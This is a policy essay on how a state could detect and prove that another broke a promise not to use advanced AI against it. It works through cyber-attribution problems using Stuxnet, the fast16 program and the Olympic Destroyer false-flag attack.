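# Detecting and proving breaches of promises not to use AI against another state

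## What a non-use assurance promises and what proof of a breach requires

A non-use assurance is a state's promise not to use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) against another state. It makes most sense as half of a bargain in which one state, the restraining state, forgoes developing advanced AI systems, while the other, the assuring state, keeps developing them but promises not to use them against the restraining state. "Advanced AI" means, roughly, systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including work that matters in a conflict between states, such as breaking into computer networks, designing weapons, and swaying a foreign public.

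Both sides could gain from a non-use assurance. The restraining state avoids a race it would probably lose. The assuring state has one fewer rival and a lower risk that a frightened rival attacks before the lead becomes overwhelming. A close counterpart in nuclear diplomacy is the negative security assurance, a nuclear power's promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. In 1995 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave such promises to the treaty's non-nuclear members, though four of the five powers attached exceptions.

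Recent writing treats an AI non-use assurance mostly as something the United States might offer. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how Washington could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that credible and verifiable commitments could reassure states outside a US-led AI project. Aarne and Petrie (2025) come closest to the full bargain with the "sovereignty guarantee" they describe in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In one version, a leading state promises not to deploy powerful non-nuclear offensive capabilities that would threaten others, and lagging states let it keep developing AI. Aarne and Petrie note that a lagging state might refuse because it would be at a massive technological and economic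 disadvantage by the time some unforeseen technology arrived. It may prefer to use its leverage early and insist on a rough balance of AI power instead. This objection is stronger for a state that has also stopped its own AI development.

Other arrangements do not rely on a non-use promise. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires every party to prohibit the development of superintelligence within its own borders, so no party should have a superintelligence that it could promise not to use. At the other extreme, a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning the race, a strategy that *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls the "Vassal's Wager". A non-use assurance turns that hope into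 an explicit commitment, but this is an improvement only to the extent that someone can detect a breach.

No state appears to have given such an assurance as of December 2026. The closest commitments are between the United States and China, and neither country gives anything up under them. At a Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification and do not amount to arms control. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according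 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule concerns who decides, so a human officer who ordered an AI system to black out a third country would be complying with it.

### Why a nuclear breach is easier to see

A state that breaks a promise not to use nuclear weapons cannot hide the attack from its victims. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and radar tracks its path, which analysts can trace back to a launch site. After the explosion, laboratories can learn a good deal about the bomb's material and design from the debris. A bomb smuggled into a harbour by ship would leave no flight path to trace, and governments might argue for months about whose it was, but they would still agree that an attack had happened.

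The hostile acts for which advanced AI seems most useful are mostly hard to detect or to distinguish from ordinary events. An intruder in a computer system can copy files and leave the originals in place, and the dwell time, the time between the intruder's entry and its discovery, may be months or years. Sabotage can make equipment wear out early, which also happens without sabotage. Covert persuasion is probably the hardest to identify. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway a foreign public while hiding who is behind it. Many of the people who end up repeating its message are sincere citizens, and the resulting shift in public opinion looks much like one that happened without covert pressure.

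Edwards (2017) similarly contrasts digital evidence with evidence of nuclear or biological events. People can copy, alter, create or delete digital records in a way that has no equivalent for those events, and an attacker can pass off an attack as an accident or as incompetence. Edwards adds that it is hard to disguise an attack completely, but equally hard to guarantee where the digital evidence came from.

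Proving a breach poses two difficulties. The first is detection, or noticing that a hostile act has taken place, and the second is attribution, or establishing who carried it out and on whose behalf. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines forty-eight propositions about the character of cyber conflict collected by other scholars, including that cyber operations are hard to observe directly and that quick or exact attribution is difficult. The victim of a nuclear strike knows it has been attacked and can put all its effort into attribution, whereas the victim of an intrusion may never notice it and so never ask who did it.

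### The four elements of proof

To show that the assuring state has broken its promise, a restraining state has to establish four things:

1. that a hostile act occurred;
2. who carried it out;
3. that they acted for the assuring state;
4. that they used a covered AI system, meaning one whose use the promise rules out.

In a hypothetical case, on a cold January evening, circuit breakers open at six substations in a restraining state within four minutes, and two million people lose power for nine hours.

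Grids fail for many ordinary reasons, such as ice, a worn relay, a bad software update or an engineer who types the wrong number. The grid company will rightly look at those first. Suppose its staff find that the breakers opened on valid commands, that the commands came from one engineer's workstation, and that the engineer was on a plane at the time with no connection to the network. An accident would then be hard to believe. However, if an intruder had wiped the workstation's records, the company might have been unable to determine the cause. A more patient intruder might have shortened the transformers' life by a few years without causing a blackout, and there might have been no inquiry at all. Rid and Buchanan (2014) observe in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that the amount of damage frequently determines how much effort goes into attribution, and that a lack of perceived damage can end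 the process before it properly starts.

Investigators next look for the people behind the intrusion. The workstation had been contacting a rented server abroad, the same one used in an earlier break-in at an engineering firm. After some months, the investigators trace both intrusions to a small security company in the assuring state's capital. They have the names and even photographs of the staff.

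This does not yet implicate the assuring state. The company might have had a criminal client, or a third state that wanted to wreck the bargain might have hired it because of its location. The server trail might also be a false flag, planted by an attacker to make someone else appear responsible. Even a genuine trail can leave the state's role unclear. Lohn notes that criminals often work from countries that protect them, that the host government may direct or influence them, and that some criminal groups include state hackers who are moonlighting. To implicate the state, investigators need an order, a contract, a payment or a witness.

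Suppose they get a record of payment to the company from the assuring state's military intelligence service, with a description of the job. That would prove a grave hostile act by the state, but not a breach of the non-use assurance, because skilled people could have carried out the whole attack by hand. Hackers cut the power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 without any advanced AI. The malicious code on the workstation doesn't reliably show whether a person or a model wrote it. Even proof that a model wrote it would not establish which model it was or whether the promise covered that model.

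The best evidence on this last element would be activity logs, which record what users asked a model to do and what it did. The location of those logs, if they exist, depends on the kind of model. A hosted model runs on its developer's or a provider's servers, so a company under the assuring state's jurisdiction, or that state's own armed forces, may hold the records of its use. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer has no record of what people do with it. Even if investigators somehow identified the assuring state's own best model as the one used, its government could reply that a thief had used a stolen copy. That reply would have some support. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), a summary of a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts, participants warned that leading AI companies protected their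 models poorly given the models' strategic value, and that an intruder could get in without the company noticing.

Nuclear promises have no equivalent of this problem, since a nuclear explosion is itself proof that someone used a nuclear weapon.

The uncertainties also compound. Let p₁ be the probability that there was a hostile act, p₂ the probability that the accused people did it given that there was one, p₃ the probability that they acted for the assuring state given all that, and p₄ the probability that they used a covered system given the rest. The probability that the whole accusation is right is then

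p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

If investigators are 90 per cent sure at each step, the product is about 66 per cent. If they are 80 per cent sure at each step, it is about 41 per cent. So a restraining state could be fairly confident of every link and still have to think it more likely than not that its accusation is wrong somewhere. (In practice one excellent source, say an official who watched the operation, could raise several of these numbers at once.)

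### How investigators attribute an intrusion

Specialists usually use "attribution" to mean identifying the middle two elements, the people and their employer, and they have a fairly settled way of doing it. Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than as a technical puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. On the technical level, investigators ask how the intruders got in and what their tools did. On the operational level, they work out how the whole attack was structured and build a profile of the attacker. On the strategic level, they ask who is responsible, why, and what response is appropriate. The levels have no fixed order, and a finding on any of them can send investigators back to the others.

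Investigators usually begin with an indicator, a technical trace such as a server address or a piece of code that they use to link an intrusion to an operator. In the grid case, the indicators are the unfamiliar program on the engineer's workstation and the address it contacted. Analysts compare these with records of past intrusions. A match is useful and easy to obtain, but an attacker who has read the same records can fake one. Sometimes the first warning comes from elsewhere, such as an intelligence source or a political crisis that leads officials to look for an intrusion.

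Working habits can also help identify intruders. They keep office hours, take their own country's holidays off, misspell the same words and reuse tools they like. Code can be especially revealing. The makers of Duqu, a spying program discovered in 2011, had worked from the source code of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Anyone could collect finished copies of Stuxnet from infected machines, but source code does not normally circulate, so its use in Duqu tied the two programs to the same people, or to people who shared their work. AI may weaken this kind of evidence. An AI agent, a model that takes a series of actions with software tools and little or no human direction, can work at any hour and write its code comments in whatever language its user prefers. The experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists expected even short-lived autonomy of this sort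 to create new problems for attribution.

The next source of evidence is infrastructure, meaning the servers, domain names and accounts the intruders worked through. States keep deniable networks for this purpose, and a server's location is weak evidence of who rented it. But somebody had to register the account, pay for it and log in to manage it, and people make mistakes over the years. A single login from an office connection can identify them, even if they carefully routed the rest of their traffic.

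Investigators also consider who would want this grid to fail in this particular week. If the blackout came with a demand, the demand would narrow the list of suspects considerably, because an attacker who wants to coerce a state has to tell it what to do. An attacker who only wants to weaken the restraining state need not communicate anything. Motive alone is weak evidence, because several states may have one, and someone staging a false flag would pick a victim that the state being framed had a motive to attack.

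A competent private company could, in principle, obtain all the evidence described so far, but intercepted communications and human sources are mostly out of its reach. An intelligence service may have a recording of the officer who gave the order, or an informant who saw it in writing. Rid and Buchanan use the intelligence term "aperture" for the range of sources investigators can draw on. Two teams with the same forensic evidence can reach quite different levels of confidence because one has a wider aperture. A restraining state is likely to have a narrower aperture than the state it suspects, and may depend on what an ally chooses to share.

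A wider range of evidence matters most for the political questions, because Rid and Buchanan find that uncertainty is likely to grow as the questions move from the technical to the political. Forensic traces can settle how the intruders got in, but explaining why they did it requires hypotheses and judgment, and more technical detail may not help. In the grid case, the claim with the gravest political consequences, that the assuring state was behind the blackout, is therefore likely to be less certain than the claim about how the breakers opened.

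Attribution is difficult but not hopeless. Egloff argues in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that the process is tedious but states have become better at it, and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, investigators have attributed much of the significant activity. However, they cannot attribute operations that go undetected.

### Knowing and proving

People often use "attribution" to mean an analyst's judgment, a government's public accusation or a legal finding. An analyst's judgment is a statement of probability, such as "we assess with high confidence that this company acted for that service". It may be wrong, and the analyst may later revise it. A government's public accusation is a political act. Ministers may keep quiet despite a high-confidence judgment because trade talks are under way or because they fear escalation, and they may accuse on thinner evidence than their analysts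 would like. A legal finding comes from a court or tribunal that has tested the evidence against a standard of proof, normally after hearing the other side.

An indictment is an accusation that has not been proven in court, though its legal form can make it look like a finding. In May 2014 American prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking US companies. The indictment was detailed and public, but it gave only one side's case, and the accused were in China, out of the court's reach.

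A public accusation may also lead the offenders to abort the operation, change tactics or respond in public, as Rid and Buchanan point out. Some barely react, such as the operators of the NetTraveler spying campaign, who moved their control servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

A state knows of a breach when it has good enough grounds for its own decisions, but to prove the breach it must give other people grounds they will accept, including people who have reasons not to. The United States attributed the 2014 attack on Sony to North Korea. Edwards recounts that outside experts were sceptical until further evidence, some of it from the FBI, gave them more to check.

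In the bargain over AI, proof of a breach is mainly for third parties. The assuring state's leaders presumably already know whether they ordered the attack, though an agency might have acted without telling them. The restraining state needs to convince its allies, neutral governments and perhaps a court, because they could penalize the assuring state or agree that the restraining state is now free to resume its own AI development. They will have to weigh a powerful state's denial against digital evidence that its accuser could have forged.

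Disclosing the most convincing evidence often means losing the source it came from. If the restraining state plays the recording of the officer giving the order, the assuring state learns which line is tapped and stops using it. If it publishes the payment record, counter-intelligence officers can list the people who had access to that file, and one of them may be imprisoned or killed. Even a careful summary can reveal how far the restraining state had reached into a network. States usually weigh this loss against the benefit of a persuasive accusation, and often decide to protect the source.

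Losing secret access to the assuring state harms a restraining state more than usual, because it has already given up the systems that might have helped it watch for intrusions. That access may be its only independent way to check whether the promise still holds. Revealing it to prove that January's blackout was a breach could leave the state unable to detect the next operation, but if it keeps the access secret, it cannot show evidence of the breach it knows about.

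A government can make its case without publishing all its evidence. It can brief a few allies in private and ask them to vouch for its conclusion, or it can withhold the intercept and publish the server addresses and the code, which a security company could check independently. In the grid case, publishing the addresses and code would probably persuade most people that an attack had happened, and many of them that the small company in the capital carried it out. It would give much less support to the claim that the company was working for the state, which rested on the payment record, and none to the claim that the company used a covered AI system.

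## Stuxnet: sabotage that looked like equipment failure

Stuxnet was a computer program that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz from about 2007 until outsiders discovered it in 2010. Although it used nothing that would now count as advanced AI, it is probably the best available test of the first element of proof, that a hostile act occurred, because it caused a kind of damage that the plant's equipment also suffered without sabotage.

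Natanz enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas fast enough to separate its lighter atoms from its heavier ones. Iran's engineers linked the machines in groups of 164, which they called cascades. Their model, the IR-1, broke so often that they had laid out the plant for quick replacements. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body whose inspectors visited Natanz, said that as many as 10 per cent could fail in a normal year, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

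### How the program hid the damage

The earliest known version of Stuxnet attacked the valves that let gas in and out of the centrifuges. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the American security company Symantec, reconstructs the steps from the code. The program waited about a month, until the plant was running steadily, and recorded the normal instrument readings. It then closed the valves on most of the centrifuges in six cascades, so that the gas could not escape, and played back the recording. An operator would have seen normal readings on the screen. If the operator tried to change a valve setting during the attack, the program blocked the change.

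Versions from 2009 onwards instead changed the speed of the centrifuges through the frequency converters that control their motors. Symantec's main dossier on Stuxnet describes a slow cycle. The program monitored the converters for about 13 days to check that they were running in the expected range, then raised their frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. After about 27 days of normal running, it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz, restored it to 1,064 hertz within the hour, and later repeated the cycle.

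Iran often ran its IR-1 centrifuges at about 1,007 hertz, and at 1,410 hertz their aluminium rotors would probably fly apart. Stuxnet sped them up for fifteen minutes, which may have been too short to reach that speed. Albright and colleagues calculate that a rotor would have reached between 1,324 and 1,381 hertz, which might or might not have broken it. They could not tell whether the attackers wanted to destroy the centrifuges quickly or just make more of them fail.

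During the attacks, Stuxnet turned off the converters' warnings. It also hid its changes to the controllers, the small industrial computers that ran the equipment. An engineer who inspected a controller's code would have found nothing wrong.

### A plant that was already breaking

The IAEA's quarterly reports recorded trouble at Natanz but did not identify the cause. In one block of eighteen cascades, known as A26, twelve were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in early November. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected eleven of the eighteen. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at its peak.

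At a failure rate of 10 per cent a year, about 870 of 8,692 centrifuges would break annually, or a little over 200 every three months. The expected number for Natanz was lower still, because many of its machines were idle. Losing 1,000 in a few months was therefore far more than expected, but a bad batch of centrifuges could also have caused it. One suggestion was that A26 was the first block Iran had built from its own parts, and that some of those parts were faulty. Albright and colleagues doubted this, partly because the machines had run for so long before failing, but they could not rule it out. Production figures did not help settle the question, because the plant's monthly output of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were breaking.

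The failure rate that investigators treated as normal may have included some sabotage. In mid-2008 an official from a government that followed the programme closely said that Iran was running its centrifuges below their design speed so that fewer would break. Albright and colleagues took this as confirmation that the IR-1 was unreliable even without Stuxnet, which they believed had reached Iran in 2009. But the valve-closing version was circulating by November 2007. Nobody knows whether it did much damage, but if it did, investigators were comparing the losses of 2009 with a period already affected by sabotage.

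### How outsiders found it

The valve-closing version spread only through project files for the Siemens software that engineers used to program the controllers. Later versions also exploited flaws in Windows to spread through USB sticks and office networks, which improved their chances of reaching computers cut off from the internet. Symantec traced the infections it could reconstruct to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which the attackers infected in mid-2009 and again in spring 2010. The program spread from these organisations to their partners and then to strangers. By late September 2010 it was on about 100,000 computers, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran.

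On 17 June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a security firm in Belarus, reported Stuxnet. By then it had begun to crash computers outside Natanz, according to Zero Day's 2026 article *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. VirusBlokAda's report described how Stuxnet spread but not its purpose. On 6 August Symantec announced that Stuxnet could hide code on industrial controllers, but analysts still could not tell what equipment those controllers ran. On its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* page, Symantec asked outside experts for help, because an address in the code could belong to a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt.

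By November the analysts knew that Stuxnet attacked only where it found at least 33 frequency converters from two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. Albright and colleagues, at a Washington institute that studies nuclear programmes, could then connect the code to Natanz because its instructions included 1,064 hertz, the design speed of the IR-1 centrifuges there. The official had given them that figure in 2008.

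Iran halted enrichment at Natanz in mid-November 2010 without giving a reason. On 23 November Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said that Westerners had sent a virus to Iran's nuclear sites more than a year earlier, but that Iran had caught it before it did any harm. Within a week President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad conceded that the virus had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

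Iran may have found the program before the Belarusian firm did and kept quiet. Otherwise, it learned of an attack on its most sensitive plant from foreign companies that were protecting other customers. Either way, it had reasons to play down the damage, such as keeping the attackers from learning how well the attack had worked. A restraining state would have the same reasons, but if it called a breach trivial, it would find it awkward to ask other governments to punish the breach.

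### Who did it, and how much it mattered

In June 2012, two years after Stuxnet was discovered, *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel were behind it. Later reporting added that a Dutch mole had installed it at Natanz in the autumn of 2007. Neither government appears ever to have officially admitted its part. Early on, Israeli officials had "broken into wide smiles" when asked whether Israel was responsible, according to Newser's summary of another *New York Times* report.

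Experts still disagree about how far the attack set Iran back. The figure of 1,000 centrifuges is an inference from inspectors' counts, and the IAEA did not know which converters Iran was using, so it could not confirm that Stuxnet would have attacked them. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka 2013) calls the evidence of an impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the attack may even have benefited Tehran overall. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet at best slowed Iran temporarily. Cato adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

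The growth of the stock is weak evidence against damage, because it might have grown faster without the attack. Ahmadinejad's statement also makes it hard to believe that there was no damage. For a non-use assurance, however, the size of the damage matters less than whether a hostile act occurred. Investigators had code built for equipment like that at Natanz, and Iran's president had said that malicious software reached its centrifuges. Together, these are good evidence of a hostile act, whether it delayed Iran by a month or two years.

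### A quieter program, found twenty years later

Stuxnet was discovered because it spread too far, which suggests that a program that stayed inside its target might have remained secret. *fast16* (2026), by the American security company SentinelOne, describes such a program from 2005, which corrupted the results of engineering software rather than damaging equipment.

Symantec's *Fast16*, published a month later, found that the program interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material had passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only under the shock of an implosion bomb. The program then lowered the pressure figures, so that engineers might conclude that a working design had failed. It copied itself to other computers on the network, so repeating the calculation on another machine would give the same wrong answer,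 but its makers had built it not to leave that network. It did not install itself where it found any of eighteen security products.

The engineers may well have noticed that something was wrong. The attackers seem to have added support for an older version of the simulation software after adding it for a newer one. Symantec says this may mean that the users had gone back to the older version when the results looked odd. If so, they had seen the effects of the sabotage and blamed the software. Zero Day reports that it is unclear whether they ever found the sabotage program. David Albright, the physicist who co-wrote the Natanz analysis, thinks the engineers were Iranian but cannot exclude North Korea or Syria.

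The first public clue about fast16 came in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. One file contained instructions for the agency's operators on how to react to other programs they might find on a target's computer, and its entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". That October, someone uploaded a copy of fast16 to VirusTotal, a public service that runs suspicious files through many virus scanners. Almost none of the scanners flagged it. A SentinelOne researcher found the copy in 2019 but did not work out its purpose until years later, when he and a colleague used AI to analyse it.

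SentinelOne says that fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, objects that this counts from Stuxnet's exposure in 2010, although the attack had started years earlier. The objection is right, and Stuxnet, like fast16, stayed hidden for years. Someone submitted the valve-closing version to a public scanning service in November 2007, but Symantec identified it only in early 2013, after clues in later versions had pointed to earlier ones. McDonald and colleagues add that there were other versions that nobody has recovered.

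### Counting what nobody has found

Nobody can count undiscovered operations, so researchers cannot tell whether most quiet sabotage is never found. If they know of ten sabotage programs, states may have built only those ten, or they may have built a hundred and kept ninety secret. Examining the ten more closely will not show which is true. The ten are probably also a biased sample, since conspicuous programs are easier to find.

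Leaks partly overcome this problem, because they can reveal an operation that its victim never noticed. If a leaked list named forty of one state's tools, and researchers had already described ten of them, that would suggest ordinary investigation finds about a quarter. The estimate would be rough, because a leaked list is not a random sample and may include tools that nobody used. Some leaks concern operations that never took place, such as Nitro Zeus, an American plan for cyberattacks on Iran if the nuclear dispute led to conflict. The plan became known through reporting for a documentary film, according to The Express Tribune's *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*.

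The evidence does support the weaker claim that a capable state can sabotage another for years without anyone recognising it, even when a copy of the program is in a public archive. A restraining state that has found no breach should therefore be only somewhat reassured.

There are two reasons not to be too pessimistic. First, staying hidden limits what an attacker can achieve, because a saboteur who must keep breakages within the normal range can do only so much damage each year. McDonald and colleagues infer from Stuxnet's switch from closing valves to changing centrifuge speeds that the valve-closing version had not fully met its makers' goals. Second, old files are becoming easier to analyse. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reports that two of the six AI model families tested were able to repeat the fast16 investigation, though with real errors. Such analysis is possible only if somebody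 has kept a copy of the program.

A state that looks harder for sabotage will also suspect it more often where there is none. Zero Day reports that after Stuxnet became public, Iran's engineers had reason to wonder about sabotage whenever something went wrong. A similarly suspicious restraining state could easily accuse the assuring state of a breach when a badly made rotor had caused the failure.

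## Olympic Destroyer: an attack built to incriminate another state

Security researchers gave the name Olympic Destroyer to a program that disabled computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Iran's engineers may have taken years to recognise sabotage at Natanz, but the Olympic staff knew within hours that someone had attacked them. They didn't know the attackers' identity, which is the second element of proof, and the attackers had filled the program with traces of other countries' hackers.

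### What the program disrupted

Seconds before the opening ceremony began at 8 p.m., Sang-jin Oh, who ran the Games' computer systems, received messages that something was wiping the servers that controlled logins. The stadium's wireless network and televisions failed, as did the official app that held people's tickets, so some visitors could not get in. When the staff rebuilt a server, the program wiped it again. Around midnight they took the whole network offline, and finished restoring it just before 8 a.m. This account comes from an October 2020 episode of the podcast Darknet Diaries with the journalist Andy Greenberg, who had interviewed Oh.

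Olympic Destroyer was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It collected passwords from each computer it reached, used them to copy itself to others, and spent an hour destroying files on shared drives before shutting the machine down. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, reports that the worm also disabled the lifts and gates at a ski resort, where the attackers had chosen the lift server as a starting point.

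On 11 February officials confirmed a cyberattack but would not speculate further, according to *Olympic Destroyer Takes Aim At Winter Olympics* by Talos, the security research team of the network-equipment maker Cisco.

### Clues to three countries

Within about two weeks, analysts and journalists had connected the program to North Korea, China and Russia. One file name in the program resembled names that a branch of Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group, had used in a theft from a bank in Bangladesh, and the program's code for wiping large files followed the same unusual logic as the branch's code. In *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer?*, the Talos researchers Rascagneres and Lee (2018) thought the wiping code was the stronger clue, but noted that other companies had already published descriptions of it and of the file names, so anyone could have copied them.

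Intezer, an Israeli company, found that 18.5 per cent of the code matched a password-stealing tool used by a Chinese group. This is weak evidence of Chinese involvement because the tool was itself based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that, as far as it knew, only another Chinese group had ever used. Rascagneres and Lee could not tell whether this was a genuine slip by the attackers.

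The clue pointing to Russia was Olympic Destroyer's resemblance to NotPetya, a destructive worm released in Ukraine in 2017 and widely blamed on Russia. Both worms stole passwords with code derived from Mimikatz and spread through the same legitimate Windows tools, but the attackers wrote Olympic Destroyer from scratch. They also included unused pieces of a public demonstration of EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that NotPetya used. Microsoft reported that Olympic Destroyer used a related exploit, then withdrew the claim a couple of days later.

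Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, warned that incomplete analysis of code similarities could produce a coherent case for blaming North Korea, China or Russia. An analyst could blame any of the three by accepting weak enough similarities as matches.

### How Kaspersky exposed the forgery

Kaspersky then found evidence against North Korea that looked much stronger. Microsoft's standard programming tools write a block of data called the Rich header into almost every Windows program they build. It lists the tools, their versions and the number of components each one produced, and few programmers know it is there. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component was identical to one in a Lazarus program and matched no other file Kaspersky knew of, harmless or malicious.

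The analysts noticed the match on 13 February and thought it was too good to be true. According to their technical account on Securelist, they first decoded the header, which described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's toolset. This description fitted the Lazarus program but not the wiper, which referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 was current. The wiper also contained a start-up routine that only the 2010 version of the toolset produces.

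Next, they reconstructed the wiper's code and built it with Visual Studio 2010. The result was almost identical to the wiper except for its header, which was completely different and listed the 2010 tools. A standard build could not have produced both the wiper's code and its header, so somebody must have copied the header from the Lazarus program.

A second copy of the wiper supported this conclusion. Someone in France had uploaded it to a virus-scanning service on the day of the attack, and its header was genuine. It also lacked the one-hour delay before shutdown and, if its timestamp was accurate, was created minutes before the ceremony. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers had made it in a hurry and forgotten to add the false header.

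Kaspersky published its findings on 8 March, according to *The Olympic False Flag* (Kaspersky, 2018). As a Russian company, Kaspersky had an obvious reason to be careful about whom it blamed, and sceptics might have doubted its motives for clearing North Korea. But it identified the files it had used, so another laboratory with copies could repeat the test without trusting Kaspersky.

### From the forged header to a Russian military unit

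The forgery did not completely rule out North Korea, because Lazarus could have planted false evidence against itself and expected researchers to see through it. Kaspersky thought this unlikely. The plan would have depended on how clever the researchers were, and North Korea had no apparent motive to spoil a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending.

The forgery also did not show who was responsible. The attackers had rented servers and hidden their connections through services that Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, had used before, but Kaspersky could not rule out that they were trying to frame Sofacy too.

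Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, made more progress by studying the infected Word documents that the attackers had emailed to Olympic targets instead of the worm itself. Darknet Diaries describes how he found a small set of similar documents made with the same tool, some of them aimed at Ukrainian government agencies and activists. He then traced the internet addresses that the documents contacted, and every address those sites had previously used. After a few steps, he reached a domain, account-loginserve.com, that he recognised from an FBI alert about the hackers who had broken into American state election systems in 2016. In July 2018, American prosecutors attributed the election intrusions to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

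Anonymous US intelligence officials had blamed Russia much sooner. By 25 February 2018, about two weeks after the attack, *The Washington Post* had reported their belief that Russia had tried to make North Korea look responsible, according to techyes' *Russia was behind the cyberattack during the opening ceremonies*. Kaspersky complained that such reports contained nothing anyone could verify.

Governments took another 32 months to make the accusation officially. A grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of Unit 74455 on 15 October 2020, and the US Department of Justice announced the charges on 19 October. The indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), accuses two of them of writing parts of Olympic Destroyer and says that the unit deliberately imitated Lazarus in a "false flag" operation. It describes one officer drafting a fraudulent email from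 the International Olympic Committee (IOC) on 28 November 2017, and his colleagues sending a version with a different signature later that day. Greenberg took such details as a sign that Western intelligence had got inside the unit's networks.

*UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), published on the day of the American announcement, was the British government's first public attribution of the attack. It said that the GRU had posed as both North Korean and Chinese hackers, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was at least 95 per cent certain which unit was responsible. It did not include the intelligence behind that judgment.

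The motive is persuasive, but it doesn't quite fit the timing. The indictment calls the attack a response to the IOC's decision on 5 December 2017 to stop Russian athletes competing under their own flag, as a penalty for state-sponsored doping, but it dates the first preparations to early November. The most likely explanation is that the attackers were angry about the whole dispute, which had already kept 111 Russian athletes out of the 2016 Summer Games. Russia denied any attack on the Olympics before one took place. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) acknowledges that the charges remain unproven.

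The case against Unit 74455 is strong and rests on much more than the worm's code. Prosecutors thanked the governments of South Korea, Ukraine, New Zealand and Britain, as well as Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter, for their help. Few restraining states could get that much help, especially against the country with the most advanced AI.

### Disguising a breach, and forging one

An assuring state that broke its promise could disguise the attack in the same way. It would gain a good deal even if neutral governments only considered the matter unresolved. Cisco Talos expected a culprit to deny an accusation by citing mistaken findings that outside researchers had published in good faith. The delay would also help the assuring state, because its AI would continue to improve for 32 months while the restraining state waited for evidence that would justify resuming its own development.

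A third state could also forge a breach to wreck the bargain. A rival of the assuring state might want to see it punished, or a neighbour might want the restraining state back in the race on its side. Even a faction within the restraining state might forge a breach to end restrictions it disliked. The consequences could go well beyond the bargain. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) observed that a mistaken American accusation against North Korea could have meant sanctions or war. An assuring state that had kept its promise would struggle to defend itself, since a guilty state would issue the same denial.

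It is hard to guard against both dangers at once. If the restraining state and its allies demand very strong proof, a forger is less likely to succeed, but the assuring state can more easily get away with a disguised attack. Lower standards of proof have the opposite effect.

Forgery also reduces the value of genuine evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all Lazarus programs contained a certain header and that one in a thousand other programs contained it by chance. Finding the header would multiply the odds that Lazarus was responsible by 500. If other attackers forged it in one in twenty of their programs, finding it would multiply the odds by only about 10, even when Lazarus was responsible.

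### Whether code can identify its author

A header shows which tools a programmer used, but it is easy to copy once someone knows about it. Programming style might be a better guide to who wrote the code, because it consists of many small habits, such as how a person names things, lays out lines and structures a calculation.

In the best-known early experiment, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues (2015) trained a classifier on code from Google Code Jam, a competition in which everyone solves the same problems, so that differences between entries reflected the programmers more than the tasks. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier chose the right author 94 per cent of the time among 1,600 programmers, and 98 per cent among 250. Some of the same researchers later found that a programmer's style survives compilation, the conversion of source code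 into a program a computer can run. This matters because investigators of an attack usually have only the compiled program.

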